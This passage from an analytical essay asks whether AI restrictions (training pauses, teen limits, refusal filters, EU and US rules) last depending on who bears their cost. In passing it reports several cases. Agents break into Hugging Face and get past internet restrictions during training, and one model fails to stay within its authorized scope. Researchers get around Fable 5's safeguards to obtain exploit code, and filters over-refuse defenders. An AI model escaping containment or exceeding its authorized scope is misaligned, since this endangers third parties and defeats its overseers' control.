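Investigations fit the timing less well. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, but he did so in September, after the first pause. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, may have influenced OpenAI earlier. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the agency's investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It is not clear when the companies learned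 of the investigation.

OpenAI may also have cared about the strangers its agents could harm, but the August and September pauses cannot show this. A selfish company facing a serious legal threat would have paused too, so both pauses fit the cost-bearer rule.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder case for the rule. Amodei said it was a precaution, not a response to any known or suspected incident. The company planned to use the time to move staff to safety work and build computing systems that protect its models from theft. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, it had already reassigned dozens of employees and was about to move more than 100 others. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the stock market debut, when investors had good reason to want the next model soon. He called the setbacks in launching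 models "costly delays".

If his explanation is true, this is the clearest case of a developer bearing a cost to protect outsiders. But preventing the theft of its models also protects the company. The agency investigating OpenAI was investigating Anthropic too, and Anthropic's models had already broken into other companies' systems during tests. The delay was also politically useful. Amodei announced it in an essay that called for laws on the pace of AI development, and he presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards the rules he proposed. Such laws would impose the same cost on rivals and leave customers with fewer alternatives.

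Altman and Brockman published their own proposals a few hours later. They argued that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce them. Their request makes sense under the cost-bearer rule even if they care only about their own company, because each developer would lose fewer customers under a shared limit than under one it adopted alone.

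Anthropic's conduct in February and November also looks more consistent once we consider who controls the timing and length of the restraint. The old promise could have required a pause of unknown length at a time Anthropic did not choose. The new delay lasts six weeks unless the company extends it. Developers may well accept restraint that they can end themselves but avoid promises they might be unable to get out of. Outsiders can rely much less on restraint that the developer can end.

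### Has any of the restraint been reversed?

OpenAI has ended its two August measures. That isn't necessarily abandonment, because the company meant a pause to last only until better safeguards were ready. If the new safeguards protect outsiders as well as the pause did, the change is a substitution. But they did not contain OpenAI's agents reliably. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, and on 20 September an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then stopped again, so it had not abandoned the idea of pausing when something went wrong.

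GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI later said it had delayed the release to have more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news of the shelving. The release date alone doesn't show whether the newer model met the criteria that the older one had failed, in which case the restriction worked as intended, or whether OpenAI relaxed the criteria, in which case it abandoned the restriction under a new version number.

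A developer also gives up less by withholding a finished model from the public than by stopping training, because its own researchers can still use the model. Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public, and that keeping future ones inside the laboratories was one option under discussion. This would protect outsiders from criminals who might misuse the models, but it would do less to protect them from agents that escape during internal work. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk.

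Anthropic's delay had lasted only a few weeks by early December, so the fact that it has held so far proves little. Amodei has said the company will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January. If the safety work is unfinished and rivals have released stronger models by then, the cost-bearer rule predicts that Anthropic will start training anyway, unless a new law or a new incident has changed what it stands to lose.

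## Do limits last when most of the cost falls on users?

Anthropic bears much of the cost of its six-week delay. When a chatbot refuses to answer a question, most of the cost falls on the user, who goes without an answer or spends time finding one elsewhere. Under the cost-bearer rule, refusals should therefore last longer than pauses, particularly refusals that protect the developer from lawsuits.

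We can test whether a limit's survival depends on whom it protects by comparing two groups of limits. Limits on teenagers' chats, erotica, pictures of real people, and legal or medical advice all reduce the developer's liability. Filters that refuse dangerous questions about biology and hacking mostly protect strangers. If it matters who is protected, the first group should last longer.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

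Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in October 2024 after her son, who had formed a deep attachment to its chatbots, died by suicide. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) describes the wave of similar suits that followed. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chats by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit falling as the date approached.

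The company said news reports and regulators had raised questions about how such chats affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to the education news site K-12 Dive. It also said it wanted to set a precedent for putting teen safety first.

The chats were presumably worth about as much to a teenager in October 2025 as a year earlier. But Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) pointed out that many more families were now suing. The cost-only prediction can't explain the timing, but a growing *L* can. However, bad publicity grew along with the lawsuits, so the company may have feared for its reputation as much as for its finances.

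Teenagers lost the app's main function. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that this loss might put some of them at risk of self-harm, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company replied that it was closing the chats gradually and had given teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources.

The limit was also expensive for Character.AI, because it took the main feature away from millions of accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, cites 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared an age under 18. If cost alone predicted abandonment, this limit would be one of the first to be dropped, yet the company imposed it voluntarily.

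The company settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026, but Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued. In October it filed for bankruptcy protection, blaming "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). It had also struggled to bring in revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

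Bankruptcy makes the closure a better test. A company with nothing left has little to fear from another lawsuit, like the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example. Character.AI planned to sell itself, and its buyer will decide whether teenagers get the chats back. A rich buyer would have a lot to lose in court and would probably keep them closed. A small buyer that needs users would be more tempted to reopen them, although 40 state attorneys general have already intervened in the bankruptcy over what happens to users' chats.

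### Teenagers on ChatGPT

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules on young people, sex and violence several times over the same period.

| Change | Date | Legal pressure at the time | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, and limits on romantic and sexual role play for teenagers | September 2025 | A family's lawsuit over a suicide, with a Senate hearing about to start | Pressure over child safety |
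| Stricter rules for how ChatGPT talks to users aged 13 to 17 | December 2025 | A letter from 42 attorneys general, and bills in Congress | Teen safety comes before freedom |
| "Adult mode" for erotica put on indefinite hold | March 2026 | Lawsuits over users' suicides | A shift towards business products |
| Less practical information about weapons for teenagers | Announced 30 October 2026 | A wrongful-death lawsuit | Preventing real-world violence |

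TRT Haber's *ChatGPT, ebeveyn denetimlerini devreye aldı* describes the parental controls. Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* covers the December rules, and CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* covers the weapons limits. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, discusses the weapons limits alongside the lawsuit and OpenAI's apology over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

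The dates alone are weak evidence that legal pressure caused OpenAI's changes, because the company was under such pressure throughout and any change would have followed some lawsuit or letter. Comparing what it did for teenagers with what it planned for adults is more useful.

On 16 September 2025 Sam Altman wrote that chatbots should not flirt with teenagers or give them content about suicide, but that adults should have as much freedom as possible without harming others. A month later he announced the adult mode, so the same company was restricting romantic role play for teenagers while planning to allow erotica for adults. Concern for the public is unlikely to have changed much in that month. Adults may value such role play more than teenagers do, which would also fit the cost-only prediction, but a lawsuit over a child probably matters more.

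The teen limits also seem to cost OpenAI little. In its first report on teen use, in October 2026, the company said that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. But a small group could still be using it for hours, and teenagers who leave now may not return as paying adults.

### Adults in the teen version

ChatGPT predicts each user's age and moves people it believes to be under 18 into its teen version. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had strengthened this system. Any such system will also put some adults in the wrong version, and even a small error rate can affect a lot of people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them teenagers, and its system recognizes 90% of the teenagers but mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers:

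1. It correctly moves 9 million teenagers.
2. It wrongly moves 5% of 90 million adults, which is 4.5 million people.
3. One in three people in the teen version is therefore an adult.

A stricter setting would catch more of the remaining million teenagers, and usually more adults. Catching more adults affects how long the limit lasts, because those who pay for a subscription can switch to a competitor. The developer therefore bears a larger share of the cost than it seems to if we count only teenagers.

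OpenAI said in 2025 that it might eventually ask users to prove their age by uploading an identity document. Adults willing to do so would get the full version back. This would also make the teen limits easier to keep, because the people with the most reason to complain, and the money to leave, could avoid them.

The weapons limits apply even when a question appears harmless, so a 17-year-old who hunts with their parents loses useful answers. That teenager has little influence over OpenAI. OpenAI also restricted some things for everyone, including details of how past mass attackers got their weapons. A historian or a crime reporter may lose useful material because of this restriction, which mostly protects people they don't know.

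A limit can also remain in place but work badly. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that when children discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with the teen version, their parents often got a late warning or none, CNA reported. OpenAI had promised such alerts thirteen months earlier.

Those failures count as abandonment only if the alerts once worked better or OpenAI knowingly let them fail. But they suggest that some protections are easier to maintain than others. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse to role-play, maintaining that refusal takes almost no effort. Reliable alerts are harder because the system must recognize danger in ambiguous conversations, and false alarms annoy parents. OpenAI warned in 2025 that people could deliberately get around its safeguards.

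### The erotica that never arrived

ChatGPT's restriction on explicit material is the clearest case of OpenAI deciding to lift a restriction and then keeping it. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI had avoided such material since ChatGPT's launch, while xAI's chatbot, Grok, became known for its "Spicy" mode. Altman promised an adult mode that would offer erotica to verified adults in the first quarter of 2026. In March OpenAI put the plan on indefinite hold.

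Customers who wanted erotica could already get it from Grok, so by the cost-bearer rule OpenAI should have borne some of the cost of refusing. This fits its original decision to drop the limit. But investors were worried, and at least one executive had spoken out against the plan. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over suicides, and an error in its age checks could have exposed a child to sexual content.

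OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the hold, saying it wanted to focus on business customers and stop pursuing "side quests". This is credible because it had given the same explanation for closing its video app, Sora, less than a week earlier, and planned to double its workforce to about 8,000 as it changed direction. Businesses don't buy chatbots for erotica, so a company that depends on business customers loses little by refusing to provide it.

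The commercial and legal explanations both fit the cost-bearer rule, because the shift to business customers lowered *aC* and the lawsuits raised *L*. The total value users lost by going without erotica probably changed little between October and March, so the cost-only prediction does not easily explain the reversal.

OpenAI's limit on erotica for adults may still be fragile, because the company could launch an adult mode without changing its written rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and sexual content involving or shown to minors, but have no general ban on erotica for adults. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, by contrast, bans sexually explicit content outright.

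### Faces and film characters

When users of X began posting images in which Grok had undressed real people, some of them minors, the victims were outsiders, and many had never used Grok. By our rule, a selfish developer would ignore their distress until it faced consequences itself. Thubron reports that xAI faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions, and that the controversy forced it to make changes. The harm to each victim was equally serious before the threats. The EU has since legislated against such images.

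OpenAI's current policy forbids using a person's likeness or voice without consent where this could mislead people about what is authentic. It also forbids attempts to infringe other people's intellectual property. These clauses mainly protect outsiders, but some outsiders can defend themselves much better than others. A film studio can pay lawyers to defend its characters, while a teenager whose classmates make a fake picture of her may depend on a prosecutor. So we should expect limits on famous characters to last even without a new law, and limits on pictures of ordinary people to depend more on regulators.

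We can't use Sora to test that prediction. OpenAI closed the whole app, so we can't know how long its limits on faces and characters would have lasted. The closure also ended a $1 billion partnership with Disney.

Developers can also try to pass the liability to users instead of restricting the product. The AI search company Perplexity asked a court to dismiss one copyright claim, arguing that it arose from "atypical usage". If courts accept that argument, *L* falls and so does the pressure to keep such limits.

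### Professional advice

Our earlier example of a limit that protects the developer was a chatbot that refuses medical questions. An AI company might build in such refusals for the same reason that doctors practise defensive medicine, but OpenAI found a cheaper way to protect itself.

From 29 October 2025, OpenAI's policies banned using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without a suitable professional involved. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice. But Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, and OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behavior. The law firm Baker Donelson read the clause as an attempt to limit liability without changing how the tools worked.

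The clause took almost nothing away from users except perhaps some legal protection, because someone who relies on bad advice could now be told that they broke the rules by asking for it. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law that people who represent themselves in court were most likely to suffer, since they would keep using ChatGPT anyway. Another pointed out that a malpractice claim normally requires some kind of contract to give advice, which OpenAI had made harder to establish.

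An outsider, the insurer Nippon Life, soon tested how much protection the clause gave. A woman who had settled a disability claim with the company tried to reopen the case after consulting ChatGPT. She fired her lawyer and filed dozens of motions. Courts found that the motions had no legitimate purpose, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists the claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and practising law without a license.

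Terms that bind users give OpenAI much less protection against Nippon Life, which had not asked ChatGPT for advice. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the insurer should complain about people who misuse the chatbot (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). *Designed to Cross* argues that OpenAI should have built the product to refuse. If courts adopt that view, wording alone will no longer reduce *L*, and users may begin to see real refusals.

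OpenAI then narrowed the clause. Since 20 November 2026, it has applied to "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, and it also bans any claim that the AI holds professional credentials. The clause now clearly doesn't apply to someone who asks about their own lease.

OpenAI gave up part of a liability shield eight months after Nippon Life sued, which at first seems to count against the cost-bearer rule. OpenAI may have done so because the old wording gave it little protection. A court might not take seriously a ban that millions of people ignored while the company promoted ChatGPT for help with legal and health questions. A business that sells an advice tool is also a better party to hold responsible than a person with no money. This is only a guess, since OpenAI has not explained the change in these terms.

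### Anthropic's rules for health and finance

Anthropic published a stricter version of the same idea in October 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured it on 21 October, the same day OpenAI announced its new policy, and gives 12 November as the date it took effect. The earlier rules, from August 2025, covered ["high-risk consumer-facing use cases"]. The new ones cover eleven kinds of recommendation, including these:

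- In medicine, diagnosing a condition, changing a dose, or interpreting someone's test results to advise on treatment.
- In finance, telling a particular person which investments to buy or sell, or how to fill in their tax return.
- In credit and insurance, setting the terms of a loan or deciding a claim.

A qualified person must review each recommendation before anyone relies on it and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. General information, such as how a treatment works, is exempt.

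Anthropic's customers pay for the reviewer, and may raise their prices to cover the expense. The reviewer "remains responsible" for the accuracy of the result, which should reduce Anthropic's exposure. But the rule also protects outsiders, such as a person whose bank uses Claude to assess loans and who may never have chosen to deal with Anthropic.

One exemption suggests that liability isn't the only purpose. Where the law allows, an insurer can pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must check any refusal. A mistaken payment costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without care. Anthropic therefore asks customers to pay for human review where an error would hurt the individual.

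OpenAI isn't an easy alternative for customers who dislike the rule, because it also bans automating high-stakes actions in medicine, credit and insurance without human review. Both policies are too new to tell how strictly the companies will enforce them.

### Who runs into the biology and cyber filters

The second group consists of filters that screen questions and answers for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and kept them when it dropped its promise to pause.

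Such a filter mostly blocks harmless people, because attackers are rare. Suppose 10 in every million messages are requests for dangerous help. If a filter blocks 9 of those and wrongly blocks one in every thousand harmless messages, it blocks about 1,000 harmless messages along with the 9 dangerous ones. The harmless users affected will mostly be people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as a biologist who studies viruses or an engineer who looks for security holes.

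After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff needed to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first turned to leading models from commercial providers, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the case to show that a safeguard can block a defender during an emergency.

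The providers bore a very small share of the cost, since they lost a little business while the victims of a cyberattack lost time when they most needed it. Even so, Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders prepare a model of their own as a fallback.

The developer also pays for the computing a filter uses to check messages, a cost users don't see. It bears all of that cost unless it raises prices. Saving $1 million of computing therefore lowers the developer's cost, *aC*, by $1 million, whereas sparing users $1 million in losses from wrong refusals lowers it by only $100,000 if the developer bears 10% of those losses.

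More accurate or cheaper filters can therefore last longer. In the example above, reducing the error rate to one in ten thousand would cut refusals of harmless requests from about 1,000 to 100. A cheaper filter would reduce a burden that falls on the developer alone, though Anthropic already considers the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. It is harder to say how much greater accuracy would help with cyber filters because, according to Commey, the chance that they block legitimate defensive work has not been measured.

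### Approved access

Developers can also switch off part of a filter for customers they trust. Eligible Anthropic users can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI may exempt partners from some of its rules after considering who they are, what they want to do and how they will prevent misuse. Each exemption covers only that partner and use.

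Access programs reduce the developer's cost by a larger percentage than everyone else's. Suppose a cyber filter costs security companies $12 million a year and thousands of small users $8 million. The companies can threaten to leave, so 70% of their loss reaches the developer, compared with only 5% of the small users' loss because they have less choice. An access program then restores 90% of what the companies lost.

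| | Before the program | After the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to security companies | $12m | $1.2m |
| Cost to small users | $8m | $8m |
| Total usefulness cost, *C* | $20m | $9.2m |
| Cost to the developer, *aC* | $8.4m + $0.4m = $8.8m | $0.84m + $0.4m = $1.24m |

The total cost falls by a little more than half, but the developer's part of it falls by about 86%. The cost-only prediction is that the filter becomes roughly twice as likely to be worth keeping, though this is a simplification. The cost-bearer rule predicts a much bigger change, because the customers with the most influence no longer have a reason to oppose the filter.

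Small users, such as a student or the only technician at a small hospital, gain nothing from an access program if they don't qualify or don't have time to apply. A program that checks its applicants well is a substitution, because it protects other people as well as the filter did. But if the program approves almost anyone with enough money, the filter has been abandoned for those users.

OpenAI's history shows that an approval requirement is hard to keep when it gets in the way of ordinary sales. OpenAI used to review applications built on its models before other companies could launch them, and the wait delayed revenue for both OpenAI and the developer. According to its list of policy changes, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. In November it stopped requiring them to register and turned to automated and manual monitoring.

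OpenAI brought approval back in November 2026, but only for much narrower groups, including services that let third parties use its models directly. The same update tightened the ban on using its models' output to train competing models. OpenAI justifies the ban on safety grounds, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI from competitors while other people bear the cost. Under our rule, restrictions that combine these two features are the most likely to last, whatever their effect on safety.

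### A limit that earns money

So far we have assumed that a restriction costs the developer something. Commey's model allows for one that pays. In it, a laboratory has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and chooses among four options:

1. It keeps the model on its own computers and controls who can use it.
2. It gives the model to selected defenders first and to everyone later.
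3. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, with safeguards included.
4. It publishes the weights with very few safeguards.

A selfish laboratory picks the option with the highest value of π − χ*J*, where π is its profit, *J* is the total harm over time, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory bears. χ has the same function as *b* and *L* in our rule.

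Controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription income, keeps customers dependent on it and gives it data about how they use the model. Commey points out that these benefits remain even if the restriction does nothing for security. *aC* can therefore be negative, in which case the laboratory would keep the restriction even if no court could punish it and its leaders did not care about outsiders.

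A laboratory may therefore restrict a model more than is good for society. It may also restrict a model too little, publishing it to win users or undercut a rival's product while strangers suffer from any misuse. Commey argues both points informally but does not prove them. The mathematical results concern what is best for society, and they depend heavily on the numbers chosen.

Those results explain how a restriction can hinder defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. In Commey's baseline, while the laboratory withholds its model, well-funded attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have helped a larger share of these defenders than of these attackers, if it was equally useful to both.

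That doesn't make release the better choice. A third group, opportunists without the skill or money to find a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of the model, and nobody can recall published weights. The two averages are also only illustrative.

Under this business model, a company makes money by controlling access to its AI model, and refusing dangerous questions earns it nothing. But a developer controls a filter only while it runs the model on its own computers. A company that profits from hosting therefore has a reason to keep the model there, which also keeps filtering possible.

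### Whether the beneficiary matters

Both groups of limits have mostly lasted. Character.AI's closure took effect in November 2025, and Anthropic's biology filters began six months earlier. We can't conclude that limits protecting the developer from lawsuits outlast those protecting strangers. More consistently, the developer could shift much of the cost onto people who had little power to resist.

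The groups also overlap. The firearms limits mainly protect strangers, but a wrongful-death suit makes their deaths a legal problem for OpenAI. A company whose chatbot helped someone release a virus would surely be sued too, although Shavell's ceiling means it could never pay for the damage a pandemic causes. Some of what looks like concern for outsiders may therefore be fear of lawsuits, which makes this a weaker test than it first seemed of whether it matters whom a limit protects.

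The cost-only prediction can account for the biology and cyber filters, because they affect a small part of what people ask. It is much harder to reconcile with Character.AI's closure.

Filters will soon face a harder test. Commey reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that, by July 2026, the best downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025 tests. The institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates are based on advertised prices and only a handful of simulations.

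Refused customers therefore have better and cheaper alternatives each year, which shifts more of the cost onto the developer. Attackers have the same alternatives, so any one company's filter prevents less harm. Both changes should make developers more willing to weaken their filters for everyone, starting with cybersecurity questions, where ordinary customers have the most legitimate work.

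## Does the pattern hold when the restriction is a law?

A developer can weaken its own filter when customers start to leave. When the restriction is a law, the developer usually still bears much of the cost, but a legislature decides whether the restriction stays. The developer's lost sales affect legislators only if the developer lobbies them, voters complain, or they fear that investment will go elsewhere. Nobody is likely to sue legislators for repealing a law, so their own *L* is close to zero.

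Suppose a law costs ten AI companies $20 million a year each and saves two million people $150 a year each. The public gains $300 million and the companies lose $200 million, so the law is worth keeping. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $150, especially if they don't know the law saved it for them. If the law instead protected 200 people from losing $1.5 million each, the total benefit would be the same, but those people would have a strong reason to organize, and newspapers could tell their stories.

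### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation that sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test economic theories he thought were misguided, chiefly the theory that industries "capture" their regulators. He developed his alternative in the last chapter of the resulting book, published in 1980.

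The names and examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. The last column extends the theory to repeal.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | Example | What repeal would be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | A fight between two organized sides |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Easy once the public stops paying attention |
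| Many | A few | Client politics | Rivers and harbors | Hard, because the few will defend what they have |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | Depends on general public opinion |

When a law makes a few companies pay to protect the public, somebody has to win attention for it, often after a scandal. Wilson called such people entrepreneurs. Repealing the law benefits those companies at the expense of many people who may not notice, which Wilson called client politics. Most AI safety laws fit this pattern, so we should expect scandals to produce them and lobbying to weaken them later.

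### The EU's Omnibus

A 2026 European Union law is a useful test because it relaxed some AI rules and tightened others. The same legislators voted on both changes, so a general mood in favor of business or caution cannot explain the difference.

The law amends the EU's AI Act of 2024, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the affected uses. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

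The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, says that technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance "heavier than expected". The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* also presents the Omnibus as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive.

From 2 December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images, video or audio of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) connected the ban on "nudification" to the Grok scandal.

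| | Postponed high-risk duties | New bans |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that build or use AI for jobs, loans and similar decisions | Makers of nudification apps, and developers of general image tools that need better safeguards |
| Who benefits | Applicants and others whom a faulty system might treat unfairly | People in the images, mostly women and girls, and children |
| Compliance cost | High, and higher without finished standards | Low for a developer that already filters images, but fatal for an app built to undress people |
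| Visibility of victims | Low, since a rejected applicant may not know why | High, since victims can often see the image and know what happened |
| Cost-only prediction | Fits | Fits, because few useful products disappear |
| Cost-bearer prediction | Fits | Fits, because the victims attract support and few people will defend the apps |

The campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone refused a loan by a biased system might never learn how the decision was made, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The site also reports that 127 organizations asked the Commission to halt the Omnibus. So the people who stood to lose from the delay had advocates, but few could come forward as victims.

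Victims of nudification were much easier to find. Euronews (2026) puts women and girls at 99% of deepfake victims. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, called the ban a key demand and said AI was industrializing the abuse, according to Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*. But Finland warned that adding new bans could complicate and delay the law, in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026).

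Lawmakers also limited the burden on companies. Under the Omnibus, a company may still develop a model that can produce realistic nude images. Unless the company designed the system for abuse, it breaks the ban only when abusive output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Filters, refusal training and a way to report abuse can all count as safeguards. Cartoons remain legal, as do images made with the consent of the person shown.

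Because the duties were expensive and the bans fairly cheap, the Omnibus does less to separate the two explanations than it first seems to. The bans show that lawmakers were willing to adopt such restrictions, but they are too new to show that visible victims help a restriction survive.

One smaller change is informative because it weakened a fairly cheap duty. The AI Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Omnibus requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, partly because the old duty burdened small firms. No identifiable person loses much when a company skips a training course, so the change fits the cost-bearer prediction. However, the old duty covered every company that provides or uses AI, so its total cost may still have been high even if each company paid little.

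The other change went the opposite way. Negotiators restored a duty to register certain systems in an EU database, according to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. That duty also protects a scattered public, and companies pay for it, so the cost-bearer prediction does not explain why negotiators restored it. The cost-only prediction fits slightly better, since registering a system is cheap.

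Some changes may replace a restriction rather than weaken it. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a disputed late amendment that moves the rules for AI in machinery into separate machinery law, where the Commission must write new safety requirements. If those requirements protect workers equally well, lawmakers have not abandoned the restriction. The delay, however, is a temporary weakening, because until December 2027 job applicants go without protection they would have had under the original timetable. Late standards are a reasonable excuse for the delay, but they will be a much weaker one if lawmakers postpone the duties again after the standards arrive.

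### Colorado

Colorado passed an AI Act in May 2024 that covered similar decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 they narrowed the act.

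The costs and benefits fell on much the same groups as in Europe. A rejected tenant in Colorado is no more likely than one in Europe to know that software made a mistake, while technology companies and employers knew what the act required of them. State legislators also have more reason than EU legislators to fear losing investment, since a company can leave Colorado without giving up the American market. Developers' costs therefore affect state legislators more, and the cost-bearer rule predicts that a state law will be easier to weaken than an identical EU law.

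The cost-only prediction also fits, but legislators postponed the act before anyone had complied with its main duties, so they were responding to forecasts of the cost. Companies had an incentive to forecast high costs, and rejected applicants had no comparable forecast. Polis's doubts are another possible explanation, because he already wanted changes when he signed the act, before the later lobbying. The federal government also opposed the act.

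### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The United States government imposed a far more expensive restriction in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organizations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model without a license.

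Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

No legislature voted on the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concluded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had most likely used a 2018 export law, which lets his department tell a company privately that it needs a license. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

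Anthropic lost business, and its users, including Americans whom the order did not cover, lost access to the model. The Commerce Department lost nothing directly, but according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), it had to answer critics who said the shutdown was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. The order was meant to protect potential victims of cyberattacks, who could be anyone.

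The department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted both restrictions on the 30th. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened in between:

1. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.
2. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including a rival's, could also do them.
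3. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.
4. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

*Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reported that Lutnick's letter referred to the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risks of technology reaching people who should not have it. In public, he wrote about strengthening American leadership in AI.

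The cost-only prediction fits this case well, since a restriction that removed a leading product lasted only 18 days. The cost-bearer prediction fits less clearly. The official who could end the order bore little of its cost, which should have helped it last. But a single company bore a very large cost and could send its executives to Washington, while nobody knew who the future victims would be. Lifting the order was therefore client politics in Wilson's sense. It was also easy because Lutnick needed only a letter, whereas ending the seat-belt interlock took an act of Congress.

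Anthropic also had reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that open conflict with the government could have hindered the company's planned stock market debut. He also cited a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

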